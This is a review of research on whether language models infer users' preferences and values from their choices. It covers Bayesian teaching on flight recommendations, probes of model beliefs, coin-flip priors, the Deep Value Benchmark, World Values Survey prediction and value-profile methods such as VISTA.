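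A student who saw enough of the oracle's answers might still learn that F is usually right. The researchers report that training on more examples did not significantly improve performance, which suggests that the shortage of examples was not the main problem.

They also tested two simpler explanations. One was that any wrong answers would help, by stopping the model from memorising its training data. Gemma reached only 45% when the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time. The other was that the Bayesian assistant helped because it started with the correct prior, that every kind of user was equally common. Gemma still reached 71% when the assistant started from Gemma's own prior, and 66% when it started from the opposite of Gemma's prior. A good prior helped, but most of the benefit came from seeing how to respond to evidence.

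Another variation shows that learning preferences and acting on them are partly separate skills. The researchers trained Gemma to state the Bayesian assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, without training it to recommend flights. A program that chose flights using Gemma's stated preferences was right 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training Gemma on both tasks raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 78%.

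Both trained versions of Gemma also did better when the rounds contained more informative choices, such as one between flights that differ only in price. The improvement was especially clear in the version that learned from the Bayesian assistant. Untrained Gemma did not improve.

### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

The researchers tested whether the flight-trained models could apply the skill to hotels, which differed in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. They also tested the models in a simulated shop with descriptions of real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size.

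| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Taught right answers on flights | Bayesian teaching on flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so improvement there is less surprising. Shopping is a better test because the products have long descriptions and the possible preferences are hard to list. Models trained on flights improved at shopping but did not match models trained directly on it, which reached 81% to 84%. For Qwen, the difference between the two flight teachers was not statistically significant.

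Real people were harder to predict. The researchers asked 500 people to rate how much they cared about each flight feature and then to choose from five sets of flights. They told participants to follow their ratings, but only about 60% of the choices did so, compared with about a third expected from random choices. The untrained models did well from the start because most people wanted similar things, such as cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices.

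With real people, models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant beat the assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models cope better with inconsistent behaviour than symbolic programs do. But their assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so if someone picks one flight carelessly, it permanently rules out that person's true preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, found that the assistant's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. A program using the Luce choice rule would reduce the probability of those preferences without eliminating them. The result therefore doesn't show that the trained models would beat a Bayesian program with a more realistic likelihood.

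### Whether the trained models hold beliefs about the user

A model could learn to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing what the user wants. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for a representation of the user's preferences in the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. On their main test, the version that learned from the Bayesian assistant agreed with the assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that learned from right answers.

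The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to recover the probabilities that the Bayesian assistant would assign to each preference. In both trained versions of Gemma, the probes began to work in the middle layers, and they matched the assistant's probabilities more closely in the version with Bayesian teaching. The probes recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

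A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They averaged the model's activations over 500 conversations that strongly suggested one preference, such as wanting cheap flights, then mixed this average into its activations in other conversations. A model that relies on its belief about the user's price preference should change its recommendation when the Bayesian assistant would, and otherwise keep it. With these two kinds of case weighted equally, the version trained with Bayesian teaching did this 77% of the time. The other trained version did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Mixing in a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect on either version.

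The edit worked only when it covered 33 positions in the text and eight layers. Changing one position in one layer did nothing, so the model's belief doesn't seem to be stored in one place. When the researchers blocked the flow of information so that the model could only revise a running belief, its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather all the evidence at the end, agreement fell to 68%. The model apparently relies more on gathering the evidence at the end than on revising a belief round by round, though neither was enough alone.

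The researchers then applied the Bayesian assistant's formula for choosing flights to the beliefs recovered by the probes. This raised agreement by only two points, to 86%, for the version with Bayesian teaching, so that model was already making good use of what it had inferred. Agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, for the version taught right answers, which had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed. Untrained Gemma's ratings had similarly been better than its choices.

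The trained models also gave their chosen flights higher probabilities than the Bayesian assistant gave its own choices. The average was 74% for the model with Bayesian teaching, 72% for the other trained model, and 46% for the Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the models may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty.

These numbers aren't evidence that the models are overconfident, because they don't measure how likely each flight is to be the user's favourite. The researchers got the 46% by putting the flights' expected scores through a softmax with a rationality parameter, β, of 1. A larger β would have made the assistant look more decisive without changing its beliefs, and a β of 4 matched the models most closely. The assistant's top choice was in fact right 81% of the time. The models had learned from its final recommendations, which contain no probabilities.

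The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the assistant's is a better measure because it shows whether they are less decisive in the same cases. It was 0.61 with Bayesian teaching and 0.30 with right answers. Bayesian teaching therefore made the model's uncertainty partly reflect how weak the evidence was, even though its probabilities were on a different scale.

### Learning how someone takes risks

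The models in the flight task date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models. They gave GPT-5 and versions of Gemini and Claude a table of a customer's past investments and asked for recommendations in 25 new cases.

In each case, the customer has a budget of 100 to divide between two assets. Only one of the assets will pay out, and each is equally likely to do so. The prices differ, so spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest average payoff but leaves the customer with nothing half the time. Buying the same number of units of each guarantees a fixed payoff.

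Simulated customers differ in risk aversion, which controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and in disappointment aversion, which controls how much weight they give to the worse outcome. If disappointment aversion is *d*, the better outcome has a weight of 1 / (2 + *d*) and the worse outcome has the rest. The worse outcome's weight is 50% when *d* is 0, about 66% when *d* is 0.9, and about 9% when *d* is −0.9.

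For a fairly typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal on average after it saw five past choices, and seeing 125 did not improve them. The extra 120 choices also made little difference for most other combinations of the two traits.

GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. With no past choices to go on, it recommended the investments with the highest average payoff, which suit someone with neither trait. With more past choices, its implied estimate of the typical customer's risk aversion moved towards the true value, but its implied estimate of disappointment aversion stayed at zero. The true value was only 0.1, so this case alone would be weak evidence of a problem. But GPT-5 also did badly with some customers who were more averse to disappointment. It kept recommending a roughly even split over a wide range of prices, although those customers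 would have changed their split as prices changed.

This fits the earlier finding that models expected people to choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. It also shows that a model can revise part of a prior while keeping the rest. But a single example could sway GPT-5 too much. For some customers, one past choice led it to put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset, which makes no sense when both outcomes are equally likely.

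Other models learned differently. Claude improved across most combinations of the two traits, while Gemini improved mainly with customers who strongly disliked disappointment. Kim and colleagues say at one point that language models systematically fail to learn disappointment aversion, but their results for Claude contradict that generalization.

Three conventional machine-learning methods kept improving in almost all cases as the history grew from five choices to 125, which shows that the extra choices were informative. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a method that starts badly has more room to improve.

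*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a simulation in which a statistical program shows each user two chatbot answers at a time and learns which system suits that user best. Here too, a short history of choices was enough to capture most of the benefit of knowing the user's tastes, as long as those tastes stayed the same from one prompt to the next.

### Is the fault in the prior or in the updating?

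Coin flips make it easier to tell a bad prior from bad updating, because the correct answer at each step is simple to calculate. In Bayesian terms, the prior acts like a number of imaginary flips seen beforehand:

estimated chance of heads = (imaginary heads + observed heads) / (imaginary flips + observed flips)

A prior equivalent to seeing seven heads in ten flips gives an estimate of 70% before any evidence. After 100 real flips with 20 heads, the estimate is 27/110, or about 25%, so little of the initial error remains.

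In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that all the models they tested began with a bias towards heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed on heads did little to change this bias, especially in models not trained to follow instructions. Showing it actual flips worked better, and three were enough to make a noticeable difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most errors came from bad priors and that the models' updating was broadly sound.

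However, recent flips counted for more than old ones in the updating, as if each new flip slightly reduced the weight of all earlier ones. If that reduction is 10% per flip, the model eventually has the equivalent of only ten flips of evidence, however long the sequence. One more head would then raise an estimate of 20% to 28%, while an observer who gave 100 flips equal weight would raise the same estimate by less than one percentage point.

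In one test, the coin's bias changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. Forgetting older evidence makes sense when the bias changes, and a person's tastes may change too. But if a user's preferences are stable, a model that forgets would eventually stop improving. Even when the bias stayed constant, the models' predictions did not fully match it after 100 flips. A modest prior should have had little effect by then, so bad priors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

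Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) repeated the coin test in *BayesBench* with seven open models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The small models tended to react too little to the evidence. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but often reacted too much, giving probabilities close to 0% or 100% when the evidence supported more moderate ones.

Here, too, the probability a model gives an answer may not match how likely it believes that answer to be. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that gives "heads" a probability near 100% may just be making the best prediction. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes between models that answer at random in proportion to their beliefs and models that settle on one answer. Researchers can't infer a model's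 beliefs directly from its answers unless they know which kind of model it is.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a method, borrowed from psychology, for measuring a model's prior. GPT-4 receives some data and estimates the quantity behind them. A program generates new data from that estimate and gives them to GPT-4 in a fresh prompt, and the cycle repeats. If the model updates by Bayes' rule and gives each estimate as often as the probability it assigns to it, the influence of the original data fades and the estimates end up following the prior.

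Both conditions are necessary. A model that always gives its most likely estimate may converge on a different result. The method also assumes that in-context inference is Bayesian, so it can't test whether the model updates correctly.

The flight task gives stronger evidence than the coin experiments that the problem lies in updating. When the Bayesian teacher started from Gemma's own prior, its student still learned to adapt and reached 71%. The results probably differ because the flight task is harder. A model can do fairly well on the coin task by noticing which word appears more often. With flights, it has to work out which preferences each choice rules out, combine the results, and apply them to flights it hasn't seen. Samanta and colleagues found a similar problem with film ratings, where larger models were better at recognising which of four types a user belonged to but were not reliably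 better at predicting how that user would rate another film.

### Letting the model supply only the prior

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) separates the two faults by having a conventional program do the updating. A language model, Qwen3-32B, first estimates a person's trade-offs before seeing any of their choices, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. The program turns these estimates into a prior over utilities and updates it by Bayes' rule, using the same choice rule as the sweets experiments.

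They tested this on seven sets of real choices, most of them from surveys. The table shows accuracy before the program or the model had seen any of a person's choices. The fourth column is for the same language model predicting the choices itself, and the last is for a prior based on the choices of at least several hundred other people.

| What people chose | No useful prior | Language model's prior | Language model predicts directly | Prior from other people's choices |
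|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train, maglev or car | 26% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| London transport | 22% | 62% | 44% | 78% |
| Cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 48% | 64% |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 42% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car | 49% | 54% | 49% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 56% | 75% |

The language model's prior was much better than no prior but worse than one based on real data. When Arcanjo and colleagues swapped parts of the two priors, they found that most of the initial gap came from the model's estimates of what people want on average.

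The direct predictions also showed that the language model had trouble updating as the researchers revealed more of each person's choices. It fell further behind the program on four of the seven datasets, by as much as 17 points. On the other three, it improved about as quickly as the program but started lower. It never did significantly better than the program.

A third problem, which can look like a failure to update, is that the model's estimates come with ranges that are too narrow. When the researchers asked the model for a plausible range around each estimate, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the program could learn from people's choices at a reasonable speed. In the shrinkage formula from the student example, the number of observations needed to reach a given weight is inversely proportional to the square of the prior's spread. With a prior sixteen times too narrow,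 it would therefore take 256 bookings to move the estimate as far as one booking should.

An observer that updates perfectly from such a prior would seem to ignore the user. To distinguish this from a real failure to learn, researchers have to measure the prior's width as well as its centre. Arcanjo and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding the model's ranges and setting one broad spread for every estimate.

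## Experiments on whether models generalise the value or a surface feature

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatment options, even when this means waiting longer for an appointment, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that infers that the patient wants to make informed decisions will recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that infers a preference for family doctors may steer the patient away from a specialist who would have suited them better.

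*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which conclusion language models draw. Models have to decide whether a series of choices expresses a value or just a taste, whereas in the experiments with sweets and flights they only had to infer tastes.

### How the test works

Two features are confounded when they always appear together, so nobody can tell from a person's choices which one they wanted. Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately confound a value with a surface feature, then separate them.

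Six of their values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, including non-maleficence (not harming others) and reparation (correcting past errors). The other five are Schwartz's security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. For the surface features, GPT-4o generated pairs of opposites, such as frequent versus minimal feedback. Crowdworkers rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 20 that seemed more like passing preferences than values, were likely to divide people fairly evenly, and applied to many uses of AI.

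In one trial, a user is choosing AI agents for legal work.

| Stage | First agent | Second agent | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm, updates often | Corrects past errors, updates rarely | First agent every time |
| Test | Avoids harm, updates rarely | Corrects past errors, updates often | The model must predict |

In the first example, the user picks an agent that organises legal tasks to avoid pitfalls and reports regularly on progress, rather than one that reviews past decisions for inaccuracies and sends updates only as necessary. Three more examples repeat the pattern in different words. The model then predicts which agent in the test pair this user would more likely choose. It has followed the value if it picks the agent that avoids harm, and the surface feature if it picks the one that updates often.

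The full benchmark has 400 combinations of values, features and settings, such as healthcare or finance. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed each model 5, 20 or 40 examples before each test question. Each combination had ten test questions for each number of examples, making 12,000 in total.

### What the models did

The nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, followed the value in 30% of cases on average, and each scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also tried asking for a short rationale before the answer, and telling the model to go by the user's "underlying values and not their shallow preferences", on a smaller sample of 1,302 questions.

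| Share of answers that followed the value | Standard prompt | With reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
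| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the pattern is weak. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within a model family, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored six points higher than its smaller version.

The number of examples made almost no difference. Models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% of the time with 20 or 40.

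### Why more examples should not help

In the flight task, each new choice ruled out some kinds of user, so a model that stopped improving was failing to learn. In this benchmark, the value and the surface feature explain every choice equally well, as with the traveller who twice booked the cheaper, later flight. More examples therefore don't change the odds between the two explanations.

Examples can still rule out a third possibility, that the user is choosing at random. Suppose an observer starts by giving a 20% chance to the value, 40% to the surface feature and 40% to random choice. A random chooser has a 1 in 32 chance of making five matching choices. After five examples, the observer should give about 33% to the value, 65% to the feature and 2% to random choice, and should expect the user to take the value-aligned option about 34% of the time. After 40 examples, the observer should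 expect that choice 33% of the time. An ideal observer with this prior would gain as little from the extra 35 examples as the language models did.

The 30% therefore shows which explanation the models favoured beforehand, and is not evidence that they failed to update. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly accept this, saying the results can be viewed as a test of the biases models bring from their training data. But they also say the number of examples "did not help models", which makes it sound as if the examples could have helped.

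This prior is wrong if real users who make such choices usually care more about the value than the surface feature, but nobody has measured whether they do. Most people want legal software both to avoid harm and to correct errors, so someone choosing it may well care more about how often it interrupts them than about which of those it puts first. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values don't always guide choices and that it isn't always reasonable to predict from the value. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

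The 30% average also doesn't mean that a model gives the value a 30% chance. An observer who gave it a 33% chance on every question, and always chose the likelier option, would score zero. On average, two of the nine models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions. If each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would have agreed on only about 58%. Something in the individual questions evidently pushed different models towards the same answer.

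### Whether the models recognised the value

The results with explicit instructions are harder to attribute to a reasonable prior, because the question has an intended answer once the prompt tells a model to follow the user's values over conflicting shallow preferences. A model that could not tell which feature was the value would be right about half the time, but average accuracy was 33%. The models either kept following the surface feature or mistook it for the value.

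The legal trial shows how easily a model could make that mistake. In one example, the chosen agent keeps the user informed, and its description adds that "this transparency may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues". A model could fairly conclude that this user values transparency, which most people would not call shallow. In the test pair, the agent meant to represent correcting past errors looks for "potential communication errors" and fixes them, which also prevents harm. The wording makes it obvious which agent sends more updates but barely distinguishes the two values.

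Differences between values fit this explanation. Models followed the value 51% of the time when it was tradition and 42% when it was universalism, but did worst with fidelity (honesty) and self-improvement. The benchmark defines tradition as respect for traditional culture and religion, which is probably easy to spot in a description of legal or financial software. Models also did better with values they had separately rated as distinctive and worse with those they had rated as widely held. We'd expect the opposite if they defaulted to common values. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it shows only a correlation.

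Reasoning before answering lowered the average on this benchmark from 30% to 25%, but it greatly improved the larger models' rankings in the sweets task, where a model could work out the answer from the options each person had passed up. More thought about this benchmark's examples can't reveal which explanation is right. The models' rationales often mentioned the surface features, so writing them may just have drawn more attention to whatever was easiest to describe.

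### What the human studies tested

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three studies with people, but none measured what people would conclude from the confounded examples. One was the rating study used to choose the surface features. In another, 21 people read which combination of value and feature each of two agents represented, then matched the agents to the combinations correctly in 98% of 210 trials.

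In the remaining study, researchers told twenty people which value a user preferred and asked them to predict which of two agents the user would choose. They picked the value-aligned agent in 91% of 200 trials. This is not a human score on the benchmark, because participants did not have to infer the value from past choices and knew of no surface preference that might favour the other agent. The result shows that people can recognise a value in these descriptions when they know what to look for, and that they expect it to influence the choice.

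Language models did at least as well with the same information, at 95%. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude from the gap between 95% and 30% that models struggle to infer which value lies behind a pattern of choices. That may be true, but the gap could also arise because the benchmark, unlike the validation study, sets the value against a surface feature that the user has chosen every time. To separate these effects, researchers could tell a model the user's value and then give it the benchmark's own examples and test question.

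People might not score well on the benchmark either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 comparison of people and language models, found that small, apparently irrelevant details affected people's reasoning about everyday causes and effects much as they affected the models'.

### Earlier experiments with the same design

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, had already used results of this kind to measure what a model favours before it sees any examples. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then had to label positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews.

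The original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions both relied much more on whether a review was positive than on other features, even superficial ones such as its final punctuation mark. Language models therefore don't always favour the shallower feature. On questions about pairs of texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning.

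Si and colleagues also included a condition that the Deep Value Benchmark lacks, in which some of the examples fitted only the intended rule. When the intended rule was the less obvious one, these examples raised the instruction-trained model's use of it from about 31% to 52% on average. An observer who trusted the labels would have used the intended rule every time. This is evidence of a failure to learn, although the model is now several years old.

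*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) compared models with people who saw the same text. Each sentence had two features, such as mentioning an animal and mentioning an outdoor place, but only one determined the label. Participants guessed the label of each sentence and then saw the answer, for up to 20 sentences. The best GPT-3 model outperformed the people, but both did worse than an ideal observer that answers perfectly as soon as the examples show which feature determines the label.

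In another part of the study, people saw an instruction with the relevant category blanked out and only two examples, both of which fitted either feature. They scored about 50% on most of the tasks, as expected when nothing shows which feature matters. But when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, they were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people more than it does to models. People may have equally strong expectations about whether someone chose an AI agent for its values or for how often it sends updates.

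### What a decisive experiment would add

Comparing the models with people would require giving people the same confounded examples and test questions. If people followed the value 80% of the time, the models' prior would be out of line with human expectations, but if they followed it 30% of the time, as the models did, the models would just be making the same guess as most observers.

A second addition would be examples in which the user has to give up either the value or the surface feature. Suppose an observer thinks the surface feature is twice as likely as the value to explain the user's choices, and that people choose what they care about nine times in ten. If the user then picks an agent that avoids harm but rarely sends updates, the odds in favour of the value become (1 × 0.9) to (2 × 0.1), so its probability rises from 33% to 82%. A second such choice raises it to about 98%. A model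 that still followed the surface feature after five of these choices would be failing to learn from the user, whatever its prior.

Neither addition would show whose guesses are right. To find out, researchers would need choices by real people whose reasons they could check separately. They would also need more natural data, since a value and a surface feature rarely go together every time. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their perfect confound a "worst-case" scenario.

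### Related work from 2026

There appear to be no published results on this benchmark for the leading models of 2026, but several newer studies deal with the same confound. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how much a prior can matter when examples are ambiguous. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies identically on the cheese preferences alone. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. This experiment changed the models' own preferences by altering their weights, so it doesn't show how a model infers a user's values from a prompt.

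*APM* (2026) tests whether models can adapt their writing style to a user. It links users to styles arbitrarily, so a model can't succeed by guessing what a certain type of person would like and has to work out the style from the user's past conversations. The paper points out that on ordinary tests, a model can appear to personalise its answers by relying on stereotypes, without having learned anything about the user.

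*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a method meant to break the confound during training. The method copies a preferred response, changes the copy's surface features, and trains the model to treat the two as equally good. In the paper's simulations, the researchers know which features are superficial because they created the data. With a real user, someone would first have to decide whether frequent updates are a surface feature or part of what the user values.

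*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a reason to each choice instead. In its simulated robot tasks, the floor is always one colour in the preferred examples and another in the rest, and the test swaps the colours. A stated reason can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same choices. If the patient had said "I liked how she explained the options", the assistant would have had no cause to think family medicine mattered.

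## Tests against real people's survey answers

With surveys of real people, researchers can check a model's guesses against answers they have hidden from it. They had no way to check which guess about a user was right in the Deep Value Benchmark, because they had invented the users.

### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

Jiang and colleagues ran this test with the statements they had made from the World Values Survey. They set aside 800 of the roughly 93,000 respondents, chosen to balance demographic groups. For each person, they gave a model 50 to 200 statements that matched the person's answers, such as "I somewhat trust people I meet for the first time". The model then picked the person's most likely answer to each of 39 other questions, three from each of 13 topics, and gave a reason for every choice. The researchers used three sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

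They scored the predictions in two formats. The detailed format separates answers such as "agree strongly" and "agree", while the simpler one merges answers on the same side.

| Method | Simpler answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% | |
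| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Always giving the worldwide majority answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Copying the 24 most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |

A few demographic facts helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 survey answers did in the simpler format, and more than 200 answers did in the detailed format. GPT-4o may have been able to tell which side someone would take but not how strongly they felt.

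The 200 answers also helped more on some topics than on others. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% on religion and from 54% to 72% on trust in other people, but made almost no difference on economic values or happiness. When GPT-4o saw only nine answers, all about religion, it predicted other answers about religion with 76% accuracy, slightly better than with the 200 mixed ones.

### Why the majority answer does so well

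For every question, the majority method predicts the most common answer among the other respondents worldwide, without using any of the person's own answers. GPT-4o scored lower than this method even when given 200 of those answers, and so did every other model in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, at 64.7%.

The person's 200 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points. Using the same 200 answers to find similar respondents and copy them beat the majority method by 8.8 points. GPT-4o finished about ten points behind the copying method mainly because it had started about ten points behind the majority method. A person's answers to other questions can't show how most people answer a new one, so an observer has to know that already, and GPT-4o estimated it poorly.

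Equal gains don't prove equally good learning, though. Two hundred answers reveal a lot about where someone lives and how religious they are, so part of GPT-4o's gain may have come from fixing errors the majority method never made.

The comparison also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because both statistical methods use other people's answers to the questions they are predicting. An assistant seldom has such records when it meets a new user. But the methods' scores show how much information the survey contains, and a language model can learn to use it. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answers from about 1,600 people per question. Its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 74.7%, slightly better than copying the answers of similar respondents from the whole survey.

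A more recent paper, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), found a similar result when it tested four models against a simple table that predicts answers from demographics. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the best model only tied with the table, at 59%. On the World Values Survey, all four models did 14 to 22 points worse than the table when they had to give a single answer.

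### Which people the models predicted worst

Jiang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's accuracy between groups. Its standard deviation was 5.7 points between continents, 4.1 between education levels and 3.4 between income groups, but only 0.5 between men and women. The untrained Llama model was most accurate for Oceania and least accurate for South America.

Some of that gap arose because the Oceania respondents, all from New Zealand, gave unusually similar answers, which are easier for any method to predict. But training raised the Llama model's accuracy by 18 points in South America and by 12.5 in Oceania, and cut the standard deviation between continents from 5.6 points to 3.3. Much of the original gap therefore came from the model's lack of information about people in some regions.

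Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how much their accuracy varies between demographic groups. Llama 3.1 70B and an earlier version of GPT-4o both scored 63.7% overall, but accuracy varied between groups by 1.9 points for Llama and 2.9 points for GPT-4o, averaged over all the demographic categories.

### Describing a person's values in a few phrases

An assistant could keep a short description of a user's values instead of rereading hundreds of answers, and the user could read and correct the description. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how much information such descriptions preserve.

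One language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses some of a person's ratings to write a value profile, a few phrases about the values that might explain them. Another, Gemma 2 9B, predicts the person's other ratings from this profile alone. The researchers trained Gemma for this task. They only prompted Gemini, partly to keep the profiles readable.

They measured information by how much it reduced Gemma's loss, a score that rises when the model gives a low probability to the person's actual answer. The share of information that a profile keeps is:

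share kept = (loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with all the ratings)

For example, if the original ratings reduce the loss from 1.00 to 0.90 and the profile reduces it to 0.93, the profile has kept 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%, of the reduction. Gemini's profiles kept more than 70% on all four of the study's large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. These percentages measure how much of the ratings' improvement to Gemma's predictions the profiles kept, not how many predictions were right. In the moral judgment data, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate "rater", so those raters were not people.

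Gemma predicted how people would rate hate speech and toxic language better from profiles than from demographics, which added little. For political opinions, however, knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal. Using profiles and demographics together generally worked best.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into groups, each with a single shared profile. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% of the usable information about political opinions. These two groups predicted toxicity ratings better than the raters' countries did, and four groups predicted political opinions better than people's own ideological labels did.

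The profile groups sometimes matched familiar ones. In the political data, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although Gemini had not seen anyone's affiliation. In the toxicity data, the groups did not follow demographic lines and differed mainly in how easily people took offence.

The profiles also affected Gemma's predictions in sensible ways. Asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, Gemma gave a 92% probability to "moral" for someone who strongly believed in individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" for someone who put the collective good first.

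However, a profile can predict someone's ratings without identifying a value. One toxicity profile includes the phrase "high tolerance for offensive language", which describes how the person rates toxicity and may have little to do with what matters to them elsewhere. The researchers tested each profile on more ratings of the same kind, which doesn't show whether it carries over to new situations. They also warn that several values could explain the same ratings, just as two explanations fitted the patient who kept choosing family doctors, and that the model may choose between them arbitrarily.

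### Choosing which question to ask

Fifty answers are more than most users would give an assistant. In *VISTA* (October 2026), Xu, Adams and colleagues describe a system that chooses a few useful questions. They trained it on 3,956 respondents to the World Values Survey in the United States and Britain and tested it on 848 others.

A small network turns a person's answers into 32 numbers, each with its own uncertainty. Together they form a posterior over the person's values, although nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance. A second network converts them into a small change to the activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, whose weights stay the same.

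VISTA uses the posterior to estimate how much each remaining question would help it predict the person's other answers. It asks the question with the highest estimate, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest remaining estimate is only a small fraction of the first question's estimate.

Suppose a person is equally likely to have a traditional or a liberal outlook, and that 90% of traditional people but only 20% of liberal people say religion is important to them. A "yes" raises the probability of a traditional outlook from 50% to 82%, and a "no" lowers it to 11%. Asking whether family is important would be much less useful. If 98% of one group and 96% of the other say it is, a "yes" raises the probability that the person belongs to the first group only to 50.5%, and almost everyone says yes. After the question about religion, asking about belief in God would also add little,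 because answers to the two questions are correlated.

On the World Values Survey, VISTA asked an average of 8 of the 131 questions before stopping, and achieved about 94% of the improvement that the person's full set of answers would have given. Two questions were enough for 70%. It did less well on an American survey about medicine, science and general views of the world, where it asked roughly a quarter of the questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement.

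### What happens when the profile belongs to someone else

Xu and colleagues tested whether VISTA's predictions depended on the individual by giving the language model another respondent's profile and measuring how far its accuracy fell. They ran the same test on a version of Llama that received the person's answers in the prompt.

| Information given to Llama 3 8B | Accuracy with VISTA | Accuracy with answers in the prompt |
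|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| The average respondent's | 63.3% | |
| Another respondent's | 62.6% | 60.4% |

Both versions used information specific to the person, but the person's own profile added only about two points over someone else's. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because someone else's profile can mislead the model. The person's own profile added 1.6 points over the average profile. VISTA gets 94% of the improvement from eight questions, but the improvement is small.

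The majority answer is again hard to beat. In this sample, 73% of the hidden answers matched the most common answer among the training respondents, so always giving that answer would have beaten VISTA by eight percentage points.

VISTA had learned more than those results suggest. When the researchers predicted answers directly from the 32 numbers, without Llama, accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 72.7% for an average profile. Llama failed to use most of this information. In the flight task, Gemma was similarly better at rating what a user wanted than at making recommendations.

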